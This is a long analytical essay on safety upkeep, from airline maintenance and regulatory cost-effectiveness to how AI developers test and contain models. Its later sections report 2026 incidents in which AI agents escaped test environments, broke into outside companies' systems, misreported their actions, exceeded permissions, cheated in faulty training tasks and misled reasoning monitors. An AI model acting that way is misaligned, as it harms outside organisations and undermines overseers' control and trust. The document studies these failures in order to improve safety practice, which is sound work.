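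Studies of high-reliability organisations have the opposite bias to accident reports, because they cover only successful organisations. They cannot show whether unsuccessful ones encourage junior staff to speak up just as often. An organisation that has a disaster can also lose the "high-reliability" label, which protects the theory from contrary evidence. A fair test would choose organisations by their practices and then follow their accident rates. Air traffic control is also a doubtful counterexample to Perrow, because controllers keep aircraft miles apart, which gives them time to correct mistakes.

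### Maintenance that did no good

Airlines used to do a lot of unnecessary maintenance. They overhauled or replaced many parts at a fixed age because they assumed that old parts fail more often. The Defense Department engaged United Airlines to document how airlines had learned to do better, and two United employees, Nowlan and Heap, wrote the resulting book, *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978). According to AVweb's *The Savvy Aviator #47*, this research identified six patterns of failure and found that most parts outside the aircraft's structure did not fail mainly because of age. Replacing them at a fixed age therefore did little to control their failure rate, as the French engineering reference *Techniques de l'Ingénieur* explains.

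Suppose an aircraft part has a constant failure rate of 1 per 10,000 hours. A new one is no more reliable than an old one, so replacing it early wastes money. Now suppose new parts fail three times as often during their first 500 hours, because some are defective or badly fitted. If the owner replaces the part every 2,000 hours, each one spends a quarter of its life in this risky period, so the owner pays for more parts and failures rise by about half.

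Reliability-centred maintenance starts from what happens if a part fails, and schedules work only where it would help. Chemical Processing's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* lists four possible tasks: inspecting a part for signs of approaching failure, reworking it by a certain age, discarding it by a certain age, and checking for a failure that operators would not otherwise notice. This last check matters most for backups such as a standby pump, which can be broken for months before anyone needs it. As airlines adopted this approach, the number of items scheduled for overhaul fell from 339 in the first maintenance programme for the Douglas DC-8 airliner to seven in the one for the later DC-10.

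The old schedules are clear evidence of too much upkeep, which a count of disasters would not show. They came from a mistaken belief about ageing, and airlines had the failure records to correct it and a financial reason to do so. But metal structures do crack with age, as the Aloha Airlines fuselage did, so they still need regular inspection.

### Cheap and expensive years of life

Some safety measures buy far more protection per dollar than others. In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, Tengs and colleagues (1995) collected estimates for 587 American measures, from vaccinations to asbestos bans, and worked out the cost of each year of life saved. Some measures saved more money than they cost. The median cost was $42,000 per year of life saved, but for controls on toxic substances it was $2.8 million, and for one proposal to control chloroform from paper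 mills the cost was $99 billion. In a follow-up, Tengs and John Graham calculated that moving the same money to the best measures would save 60,200 more lives a year.

The law professor Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, pointed out that many of the expensive measures never took effect. Nine of the ten most expensive were toxin controls, none of which regulators had adopted. Regulators had also not adopted 79 of the 90 environmental measures in the follow-up. An agency that rejects a measure costing $99 billion per year of life saved is not spending money on it that could be moved elsewhere. Tengs answered that, according to experts, some firms might have adopted such controls voluntarily. Heinzerling (2002), in *Reply to Dr. Tengs’ Response*, objected that Tengs had still not identified these controls or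 said how widely firms used them.

Some of the spread also reflects disagreement between analysts. Arsenic controls at glass plants appear twice, at $2.3 million and at $51 million per year of life. The estimates leave out non-fatal illness and damage to ecosystems, and they discount future years of life at 5% a year. A year of life saved 42 years from now therefore counts as

1/1.05⁴² ≈ 0.13,

or about an eighth of a year today. This makes preventing cancer, which often develops decades after exposure, look especially expensive.

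These criticisms badly weaken the claim that environmental regulators waste money, but many cheap measures were still left undone. In the follow-up, more than half of the additional lives saved came from medicine and only about 5% from toxin control. If the expensive programmes were not actually spending money, the cheap ones would need new funds, and the finding would suggest a shortage more than misallocation. The transport figures are firmer evidence of uneven protection, because they cover rules that the government actually issued.

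### What the well-kept sectors share

Hirschman's prediction that people maintain things whose failure is sudden and visible fits airliners well, but it leaves a good deal unexplained. Car crashes are just as sudden, yet new rules for cars cost far less per death prevented than rules for airliners. Car crashes kill only a few people at a time, and the driver often gets the blame. The fiftyfold gap between African and North Asian airlines also shows that the threat of a public disaster does not produce equal care everywhere. Visibility depends partly on institutions, since somebody has to investigate a crash before anyone can connect it with a skipped repair.

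Airlines and the submarine force share at least four conditions that were missing in some of the cases of neglect.

| Condition | Airlines | US submarines | Where it was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone outside the production schedule can stop work | Regulators can ground aircraft | A separate office audits the work before certification | Shuttle safety offices depended on the programmes they oversaw for money |
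| Upkeep is compulsory | Airlines must obey airworthiness directives | The Navy tracks required inspections and their deadlines | Pittsburgh could ignore its bridge inspectors |
| Investigators trace failures to their causes | Independent bodies publish findings | Inquiries into *Thresher* led to new requirements | Most accident reports owed by African governments remain incomplete |
| Decision-makers share the danger | Pilots fly in the aircraft they accept | Designers and senior managers often join sea trials | The designers of Champlain Towers South did not have to live there |

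None of these conditions is sufficient. The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX after its first crash but did not, and the Navy's own rules allowed it to postpone the work on *Scorpion*. The list comes from comparing a few cases, so it cannot show which condition matters most.

Both sectors adopted many of these safeguards only after people had died. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) quotes the aviation saying that "checklists are written in blood". Airlines could learn from accidents because they operate tens of millions of flights a year and each crash destroys only one or two aircraft. An industry with a handful of plants has far fewer accidents to learn from, and a single failure may do much more harm.

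## How AI developers plan, fund and check safety

A handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and they have had few serious accidents to learn from. Two papers published in 2026 argue that these companies already have the organisational faults that preceded disasters in older industries. Evidence about what developers spend, test and promise is less complete, and since August 2026 some of it has counted against that argument.

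### Six lessons and four mechanisms

Kroll and colleagues drew six lessons from past disasters and listed where they see the same faults in AI.

| Fault | Earlier case | Where they see it in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poor perception of risk | Three Mile Island | Developers treat scores on standard tests as proof of safety |
| Incentives that favour output | Boeing 737 MAX | Companies reward releases and growth, and safety reviewers have no veto |
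| Permanent rush | Chernobyl | Companies see themselves in a race and release trial versions that others come to depend on |
| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank | Findings about harm go through lawyers and publicists |
| Trust in safe parts | Chernobyl | Developers add filters and assume that the whole product is safe |
| Passing responsibility down | Uber's self-driving car, which killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in 2018 | A human supervisor takes the blame for the machine's mistakes |

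One of their AI examples is a program that chose which American patients should get extra care. Its developers used past spending to measure how ill each patient was. Black patients spend far less than other patients who are equally ill, so the program underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias and still missed this. It may have been an honest mistake, but they could easily have checked the program's scores against patients' diagnoses, so the case comes close to meeting the knowledge test.

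When an internal test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds, its risk staff changed the assumptions in their model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later. An AI company could make the same mistake by rewriting a test that its AI model had failed.

Barkett and colleagues focus on four mechanisms behind the normalisation of deviance. Under production pressure, people who want to delay a release have to persuade those who want to go ahead. False assurance leads people to treat each uneventful release as a reason to go ahead with the next. Structural secrecy keeps a safety team's findings from decision-makers. Oversight weakens because companies write and enforce most of the rules meant to restrain them, and because the expertise needed to check a model builds up inside the companies that develop it.

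Both papers start from disasters and look for similar conditions at AI companies, but those conditions may be just as common at organisations that never had a disaster. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this. They chose *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they say these cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. They also accept that what they see at AI companies is consistent with drift but does not prove it.

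Some of the comparisons are weaker than they look. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are worse off because mechanisms that appeared separately in the older cases now appear together. But their account of *Challenger* already includes two of these mechanisms, production pressure and false assurance. Kroll and colleagues use the submarine *Scorpion* as an example of rushed maintenance, although the Navy's court of inquiry found that the postponed safety work had nothing to do with its loss. Their entries for AI describe the industry in general and don't give the number of companies they apply to.

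False assurance is probably the mechanism that applies best to AI developers. Airliners became safe partly because manufacturers kept designs stable, so a safe year with one version was good evidence about the next. An AI developer may change a model several times a year. A billion harmless conversations with one model are strong evidence about that model, but much weaker evidence about a successor with new capabilities.

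Barkett and colleagues also suggest comparing successive versions of a company's safety policies to distinguish drift from learning. Changes that follow new information about safety would suggest learning, while rules that loosen after competitors act would suggest drift.

### Research, staff and data work

Safety accounted for about 2% of AI research papers between 2017 and 2022, according to *The state of global AI safety research* (2024) by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University. The number of safety papers more than quadrupled over those years, but the rest of the field grew too.

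A 2% share of AI papers does not show whether safety research is neglected under the cost test. That depends on whether another million dollars of safety research would prevent more than a million dollars of harm. Many AI papers are about systems that could do little harm. If 90 of every 100 papers are of that kind, two safety papers are a fifth of the remaining ten. The count also leaves out work that companies keep private, and gives a short workshop paper the same weight as a project that took years.

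Companies' own spending on safety would be a better measure, but they disclose little of it. The company survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) asked how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. The Chinese developer Z.ai reported at least ten, working on immediate product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams without giving numbers. OpenAI also pointed to its non-profit foundation, which has committed $25 billion to health and to what it calls AI resilience, including at least $1 billion within a year of March 2026. The announcement does not specify how much of the money is for safety, and the foundation's grants are separate from what the company spends on checking its own models.

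Older evidence on upkeep comes from the people who prepare the data that AI systems learn from. Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, Africa and the United States for *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (2021). The practitioners worked in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, such as health and conservation, and 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early problem with data causes growing trouble later. For example, a model trained on clean images can fail when dust gets on the camera.

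The practitioners said data work was slow and poorly rewarded, while building models brought publications and promotion. Repenning and Sterman heard much the same about maintenance. The interviews had no comparison group, and the study did not compare the cost of better data with the harm from poor data. The interviews also predate the current generation of AI products, so they are evidence of a habit in the field, not of how today's leading developers treat data.

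### Company grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the newest broad index of company practice in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, on a scale where 4.0 is an A. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32. The other five scored below 1. Each company got its lowest grade, or joint lowest, for its plans to control AI that could threaten human survival.

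These grades reflect the experts' own standard of good practice. The experts did not estimate what each missing safeguard would cost or how much harm it would prevent, so a C+ does not show neglect. An institute concerned with catastrophic risk chose the items, and the experts were free to decide how much weight to give each one.

Secrecy also affects the grades. The five companies that answered the survey ranked above the four that did not. Careless companies may have more to hide, or graders may have had nothing to give the silent companies credit for. The institute accepts that it often cannot distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice. It could not assess spending on protecting models from theft, because companies rarely reveal it. Mistral, a French developer that publishes models for anyone to download and modify, came last. It told the news agency AFP that the framework does not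 suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

Other ratings test the models themselves. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index penalises too much caution as well as too little, as the direction test requires. Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) reports that a separate tracker found large differences in how models behave when they act on their own, and that downloadable models did worst.

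Wide gaps between developers suggest that some leave out protections that their competitors have found practical. But a developer that publishes its model cannot control it afterwards, so the same protection may be worth less for that model. A well-behaved model is also only one part of a system, as Kroll and colleagues would point out, and a hospital can still connect it to the wrong records.

### Testing before release

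OpenAI has cut the time it gives testers to check new models for safety, Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025). Testers had six months to examine GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but two years later some had less than a week with a new model. One person who tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

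OpenAI says it now tests more efficiently. Its *updating our preparedness framework* describes a growing set of automated tests that can keep up with more frequent releases, alongside slower expert studies.

Suppose a dangerous ability takes testers 60 days to find on average, and they are equally likely to find it on any day they search. The chance of finding it within t days is

1 − e^(−t/60),

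or 95% in 180 days but only 26% in 18. If automation makes each day of testing ten times as productive, 18 days are as good as 180 were before. The shorter period is therefore harmless if automated tests look for the same things as the human testers did. It is dangerous if the worst abilities are ones that nobody has yet thought to write a test for.

More recent figures come from the institute's survey. Two companies said the longest continuous access they gave any outside tester was between two and three weeks. Z.ai had not commissioned any outside testing of dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final safety tests and did not mention them in the summary it published with the model.

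OpenAI's outside testers finished after its employees had begun using the model widely. Testing before public release protects customers, but a model can do damage inside the company before testing ends. OpenAI told the institute that internal use becomes a risk in itself once a model is good at hacking, and described a system that monitors what its coding agents do.

Outside testers also depend on the companies they check. OpenAI listed the American and British government institutes and the research group METR as testers with which it had no financial ties. METR did not directly test GPT-5.5, partly because it lacked capacity. Testers need OpenAI's approval to publish what they learn before release, and OpenAI has the final say over what appears in its own reports. Google DeepMind pays its testers but says payment does not depend on their conclusions.

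Anderson criticised a similar arrangement in computer security, where vendors chose and paid the laboratories that certified their products. Some AI testers have kept a degree of independence. For example, METR published its own report on an OpenAI model and stated that the company's review did not change METR's conclusions.

Finding a fault matters only if someone can stop the release. All three responsible offices must agree before an American submarine is certified. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide. The institute wants OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the group, and finds it unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' consent. Governments can also intervene. In June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend a new model within days of its release. It did so under export controls,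 citing national security, rather than through a routine safety review.

### Promises to pause

Several companies once promised to stop developing a model if it came close to certain dangers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own, according to the institute, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a voluntary system eroding before governments have built a replacement.

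A rule that loosens when a competitor acts is a sign of drift by Barkett and colleagues' test. OpenAI's framework has such a rule, which lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed and announce the adjustment.

Such clauses are unsurprising given the economics of delay. Suppose a month's delay costs a developer $1 billion in profit, but $800 million of that goes to competitors who pick up its customers, so the total loss to everyone is only $200 million. Suppose also that the extra month of work lowers the chance of an accident that would cost $100 billion, of which the developer would bear a tenth.

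| Who decides | Cost of the month | Loss at stake | Smallest reduction in risk that justifies waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | $200 million | $100 billion | 0.2 percentage points |
| The developer, waiting alone | $1 billion | $10 billion | 10 percentage points |
| The developer, if competitors wait too | $200 million | $10 billion | 2 percentage points |

The developer acting alone needs fifty times as much benefit as society does before a delay is worthwhile. A factor of ten comes from the harm that the accident does to others, as in the cost-sharing model. The remaining factor of five comes from competition and would disappear if all developers waited together. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, says OpenAI similarly argues that common standards would spare cautious companies a competitive disadvantage.

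A company can use this argument as an excuse, but the argument is sometimes valid. If customers would move to a developer with weaker safeguards, a pause by one company could prevent little harm or even add to it. The loosened promises are therefore good evidence that competition affects safety policy, but weaker evidence that any particular change made people less safe.

### The model OpenAI held back

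OpenAI has also delayed training at its own expense, without a common standard. In July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, cites the break-in and early signs that a coming model, Astra, might have reached OpenAI's highest category of hacking ability. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks while it improved security and monitoring, and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

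In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately report what it had done, and it also went beyond its permissions without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

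This is some evidence against the claim of general neglect. Customers cannot easily tell whether a model misreports its own work, so by the market-for-lemons argument a developer would release a model that does. OpenAI had set a standard, tested the model against it and acted on the result before customers could be harmed. NASA's managers, by contrast, accepted each new level of O-ring damage.

Other motives may have contributed to the delay. An assistant that ignores instructions is a poor product, so OpenAI itself would have borne some of the loss from releasing one. It was also under close scrutiny. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) notes that the announcement came a day before AI executives were to meet President Trump, and soon after OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation. OpenAI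 released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, after a fairly short delay. Shelving a model also makes news, whereas releasing one after a doubtful test result may go unnoticed.

OpenAI has since made some of the caution permanent. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. The company says these requirements "slow the pace of model releases". This is OpenAI's own account, and outsiders have had little time to see how it applies the rules. But OpenAI tightened its rules after new information about danger, as Barkett and colleagues expect of an organisation that is learning. Its result on their test is therefore mixed, because it had earlier loosened its promises to pause in response to competitors.

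Anthropic, like OpenAI, has slowed down. It delayed the first stage of training for its new advanced models by six weeks, and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. So many public signatures are evidence against a culture of "no bad news", though they do not show what happens when a single engineer objects to a release.

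### Whether older safety engineering fits AI

The safety reviews that OpenAI introduced include safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear power and aviation have long relied on them, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed adapting them to advanced AI. A developer might claim that a model cannot damage outside computers and support this with three arguments, each of which reviewers can then challenge: the model is well behaved, its test environment contains it, and monitors would catch it.

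Developers should check especially carefully whether their safeguards can fail together. Suppose a developer has four safeguards, each of which fails 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, all four fail together once in 160,000 times. But if a single cause, such as a model capable enough to defeat them all, accounts for a fifth of each safeguard's failures, all four fail together at least once in 100 times. Kroll and colleagues warn that this habit of multiplying small probabilities gives organisations a false sense of control.

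Some critics see no need to invent safety afresh for AI. In their view, developers have abandoned ordinary software practices, such as writing down what a system must do, because they believe machine learning is wholly new. The computer scientist Roel Dobbe makes a similar case in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which draws lessons for AI from decades of work on software in dangerous industries. He and Inioluwa Deborah Raji examined real AI failures in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* and concluded that engineers have to study the people and institutions around a model as well as the model itself.

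Kroll and colleagues' best example is site reliability engineering, the discipline large internet companies use to keep complicated, constantly changing services running. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate. A service promised to work 99.9% of the time may be down for 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it uses up that "error budget", its developers have to stop launching new features until it is reliable again. Leaders can usually override the rule, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review afterwards.

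A promise to pause AI development is meant to work in the same way, by settling the decision before there is pressure to release. It is harder to keep because an AI developer bears only part of the harm from a catastrophe and may have no smaller failures to count beforehand. An internet company, by contrast, loses money whenever its service is down and can count the minutes of downtime. Kroll and colleagues accept that when safety conflicts with a company's interests, regulators or other outsiders may have to impose the limit.

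An essay on high-reliability engineering, posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2026, raises a more basic objection. Engineers in established fields start with a specification of what the product must do, and they understand the product well enough to predict when it will fail. A general AI has no such specification, and its developers don't understand it that well. The engineers at Longview could use the depth of the liquid to calculate how thick a tank's wall had to be, but nobody has a comparable formula for what an AI agent will do with a new tool and a vague instruction.

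System safety partly avoids this objection because it starts from the losses people want to prevent rather than a complete description of correct behaviour. A hospital can decide that no program may change a prescription without a doctor's approval, even if nobody can predict everything the program might suggest. OpenAI discovered that GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its permissions without having a full specification of good behaviour. But a list of forbidden outcomes is only as useful as the controls that enforce it, and an AI agent trained to finish its task, unlike a boiler with a safety valve, may find a way around them.

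The objection is therefore strongest against attempts to reliably quantify the risk from a very capable model. It is much weaker against the organisational measures that Barkett and colleagues recommend, such as giving someone who is not responsible for the release schedule the authority to stop a release, answering every safety objection in writing and letting staff report incidents without blame. These measures do not require a theory of how the model works, and they cost little compared with training it. A developer that leaves them out would find it hard to justify this by saying that AI is too new.

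## The test environments, servers and software around AI systems

Developers who test a model's hacking ability switch off some of its safeguards to find out the most it can do. Containing the model then depends on its operating environment, meaning everything an AI system runs in and relies on, including test environments, servers, networks, software libraries, power and the people in charge of them. In 2026, AI agents under test at several developers got onto the public internet and broke into the systems of outside organisations.

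Commercial products had better protection than these tests. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT. These safeguards could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less likely, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

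OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym, and each agent was meant to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack.

The agents had no direct internet connection but needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them an internal service that held copies of software packages. All the agents shared this service, and many used the same login. OpenAI assumed that the agents could get packages from the service but could not use it to reach the internet.

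Staff had seen signs that this was wrong. Around 26 May, a team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the shared service, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. By 5 July, agents had gained administrator control of the service and overloaded it. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weak points it had found, withdrew the shared login from new work and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. A day later, agents got out through another, previously unknown flaw in the same service.

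OpenAI couldn't have fixed this flaw without knowing about it, but it knew that its agents were looking for flaws in the service and had just found another. Suppose it would have cost $2 million to keep the tests closed for two more weeks and put a separate barrier behind the service, and that a break-in would cost everyone $20 million in total. Waiting was worthwhile if the chance that it would prevent a break-in was above 10%. Both sums are guesses, but the chance seems higher than that, because the agents had taken over the same service within the previous two weeks.

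OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. Hindsight matters less here than it did for the stuck gate at Champlain Towers South, because responders understood much of what was happening by the end of June. But that knowledge did not spread widely, and in early July the leaders responsible for detecting incidents still did not see the significance of the message board. This failure to share knowledge resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan found at NASA.

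OpenAI also took a week to learn about the break-in. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI linked its own agents to the attack on 20 July. It had been using AI to monitor models' written reasoning for some time, but mainly for its internal coding agents and less for research tests.

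OpenAI has since removed the package service from that environment, put high-risk work inside stronger isolation with two independent network barriers, and extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and tests. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, though its engineers improved the monitor after they knew what to look for.

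### One testing firm and several developers

Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure and found that its models had also entered real companies' systems. The models had been working in environments built by Irregular, a firm that tests AI for security risks. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so they did not need to break out of the environments. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, neither of which knew about the open connection.

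Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains why a fictional company in one test had the same name as a real website. Staff had checked the name but missed the site, which was not widely known. Irregular usually has 48–72 hours to complete an assessment of thousands of simulations. It attributes the mistake to human oversight and does not say that haste contributed, but a tight deadline leaves little time for checking.

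The incidents were hard to find by reading records because they were rare. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into something, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a reviewer who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had only a 4% chance of seeing one. Automatic alarms were difficult to use because a hacking test is full of activity that looks like an attack. But a technician could have exposed the fault in about a minute, even if no model had used it, by trying to open a public web page from inside the test environment.

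Either company could have made that check, which easily passes the cost test. Each could leave security to the other, like the client and the freelancer in the password experiments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

Other developers had also used Irregular. Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* reports that a Meta spokesperson blamed a similar break-in on a misconfiguration by the firm. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, and Irregular attributed this to the same issue, according to Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test*. OpenAI also disclosed a case linked to Irregular, separate from the Hugging Face attack.

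The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats Anthropic's cases as a fault in the supply chain for tests rather than as separate failures of four models. That seems right, but it limits what we can infer about the whole industry from the incidents. Several developers hiring the same firm is weaker evidence of a systematic tendency than several developers making the same mistake independently would be, although each could have checked the connection and apparently none did.

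Google told reporters that it had not needed to announce its case because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Gemini had stopped by itself each time, but only after guessing a password or using somebody else's login, so the containment had failed even if the model's training had helped. Google's view was similar to the reassuring views that made people less careful in the hurricane experiments, though it did work with Irregular on changes to the tests.

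Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. It now asks outside testers to work without internet access by default, to confirm before every test that the environment is sealed, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision. Testers should also tell a model what it must not do, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than "You do not have internet access", which becomes false if someone leaves a connection open. Irregular plans to recheck its fictional names before each run, since anyone can register a matching website after the test is written.

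### Faulty surroundings and faulty behaviour

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. It revised that view in September, after finding a fourth case, from January, and studying the first three in more depth. It concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning, by explaining away evidence that the systems they were interacting with were real, and recklessness, by continuing with their task when it could do harm.

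The researchers gathered this evidence by rerunning the models from points within the original records, with some details changed. Claude Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Claude Mythos 5 had kept repeating that it was in a simulation. When given clearer signs that the network was real, it admitted possible harm more readily but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

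Anthropic also believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Both judgments can be correct, because the harm required both an open connection and a model that would misuse it. In a simulated exercise with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Suppose a developer mistakenly leaves one in 50 such exercises connected to the internet, and a check before each test would catch nine in ten of these mistakes.

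| | Model that does harm 80% of the time | Model that does harm 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No check of the connection | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Connection checked before each test | 0.16% | 0.06% |

On these figures, the check does more good than the better model and costs far less than retraining. Anthropic warns that the simulated rates may not carry over to real networks. The calculation also assumes that the connection stays closed once someone closes it. OpenAI's agents found their own way out, so the model's behaviour and the use of several barriers mattered more in that case.

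The agents' own behaviour mattered most in a case from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which deliberately gave agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* says the agents took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. The institute had switched off some safeguards and had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, which Out-Law lists among the possible contributing factors. A few lines of instructions would have been easy to add, but they might not have been enough for every model, given how Mythos 5 treated the evidence it had.

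A model's persuasive reasoning can also weaken a safeguard that is meant to be separate from the model. When Anthropic tried some of its new monitors on the old records, those that review a model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to classify it as having no real stakes. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen did catch it, and a sealed network is a safeguard that does not depend on the model's reasoning.

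The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants developers to log them systematically and independent researchers to investigate the worst. Outside investigators still work on the developers' terms and lack the powers of an air accident investigator. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates and questions they would examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The team did not examine how OpenAI had handled the warnings, so the account of what staff knew in May and June comes only from OpenAI. Anthropic has given METR wider access for eight weeks, with the option of more time.

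### Training environments in poor repair

Some of the bad behaviour began in faulty training environments. Models learn to act as agents by attempting huge numbers of automatically marked tasks, each with its own small software environment. If a task is broken or its marking program is easy to fool, a model can earn a reward by cheating and will then cheat more often.

OpenAI found that this had happened to the research model that led the Hugging Face attack. During training, the model had cheated and probed its surroundings increasingly often, especially when the tools a task required did not work. The ExploitGym tests then gave it more problems of the same sort. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Impossible tasks can be difficult to exclude because, as METR points out,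 it can be hard to tell whether a particular software flaw is exploitable at all.

By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. It also discovered that it had accidentally trained on some models' private reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. It traced this error to misconfigurations and found other problems caused by accumulated messy code. In April it stopped all changes to the environments for about a month, rebuilt the software and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults. It allowed the flagged environments back into use only after they were repaired.

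To see what the faults could do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments where models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. Poor upkeep of training environments can therefore cause some of the misconduct that test environments later have to contain.

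The freeze is evidence of care as well as neglect, since it began before any of the incidents became public. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new features. Managers in a capability trap instead take people off such work to build new features. Yet Anthropic overlooked tests in its security drive, especially those run by outside firms, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about bad training environments as false alarms.

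### Exposed servers and copied flaws

The service that OpenAI's agents took over was ordinary commercial software, and many smaller organisations run AI on less protected equipment. Ollama, a popular free program for running AI models on one's own computer, accepts requests only from that computer unless the owner changes a setting, but it has had no built-in password check for requests from other computers. In *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* (2025), the network company Cisco used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to find exposed Ollama servers, then sent them a harmless question. It found more than 1,100 open servers, about a fifth of which had a model that strangers could use.

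A longer search by the security firms SentinelOne and Censys, published in January 2026, found about 175,000 Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. The number is much larger partly because the search ran longer, and it may count a home computer more than once if its internet address changed. Nearly half the hosts offered models that could use tools, so a stranger might get them to do more than produce text.

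Closing one of these servers to the public takes a few minutes. For a company whose model can read customer records, the likely harm from leaving it open almost certainly outweighs that effort. For a hobbyist, the harm might be some wasted electricity and a slow computer. The scans do not distinguish companies from hobbyists or count the owners who kept the safe setting, so they show that the lapse is widespread but not that it is typical.

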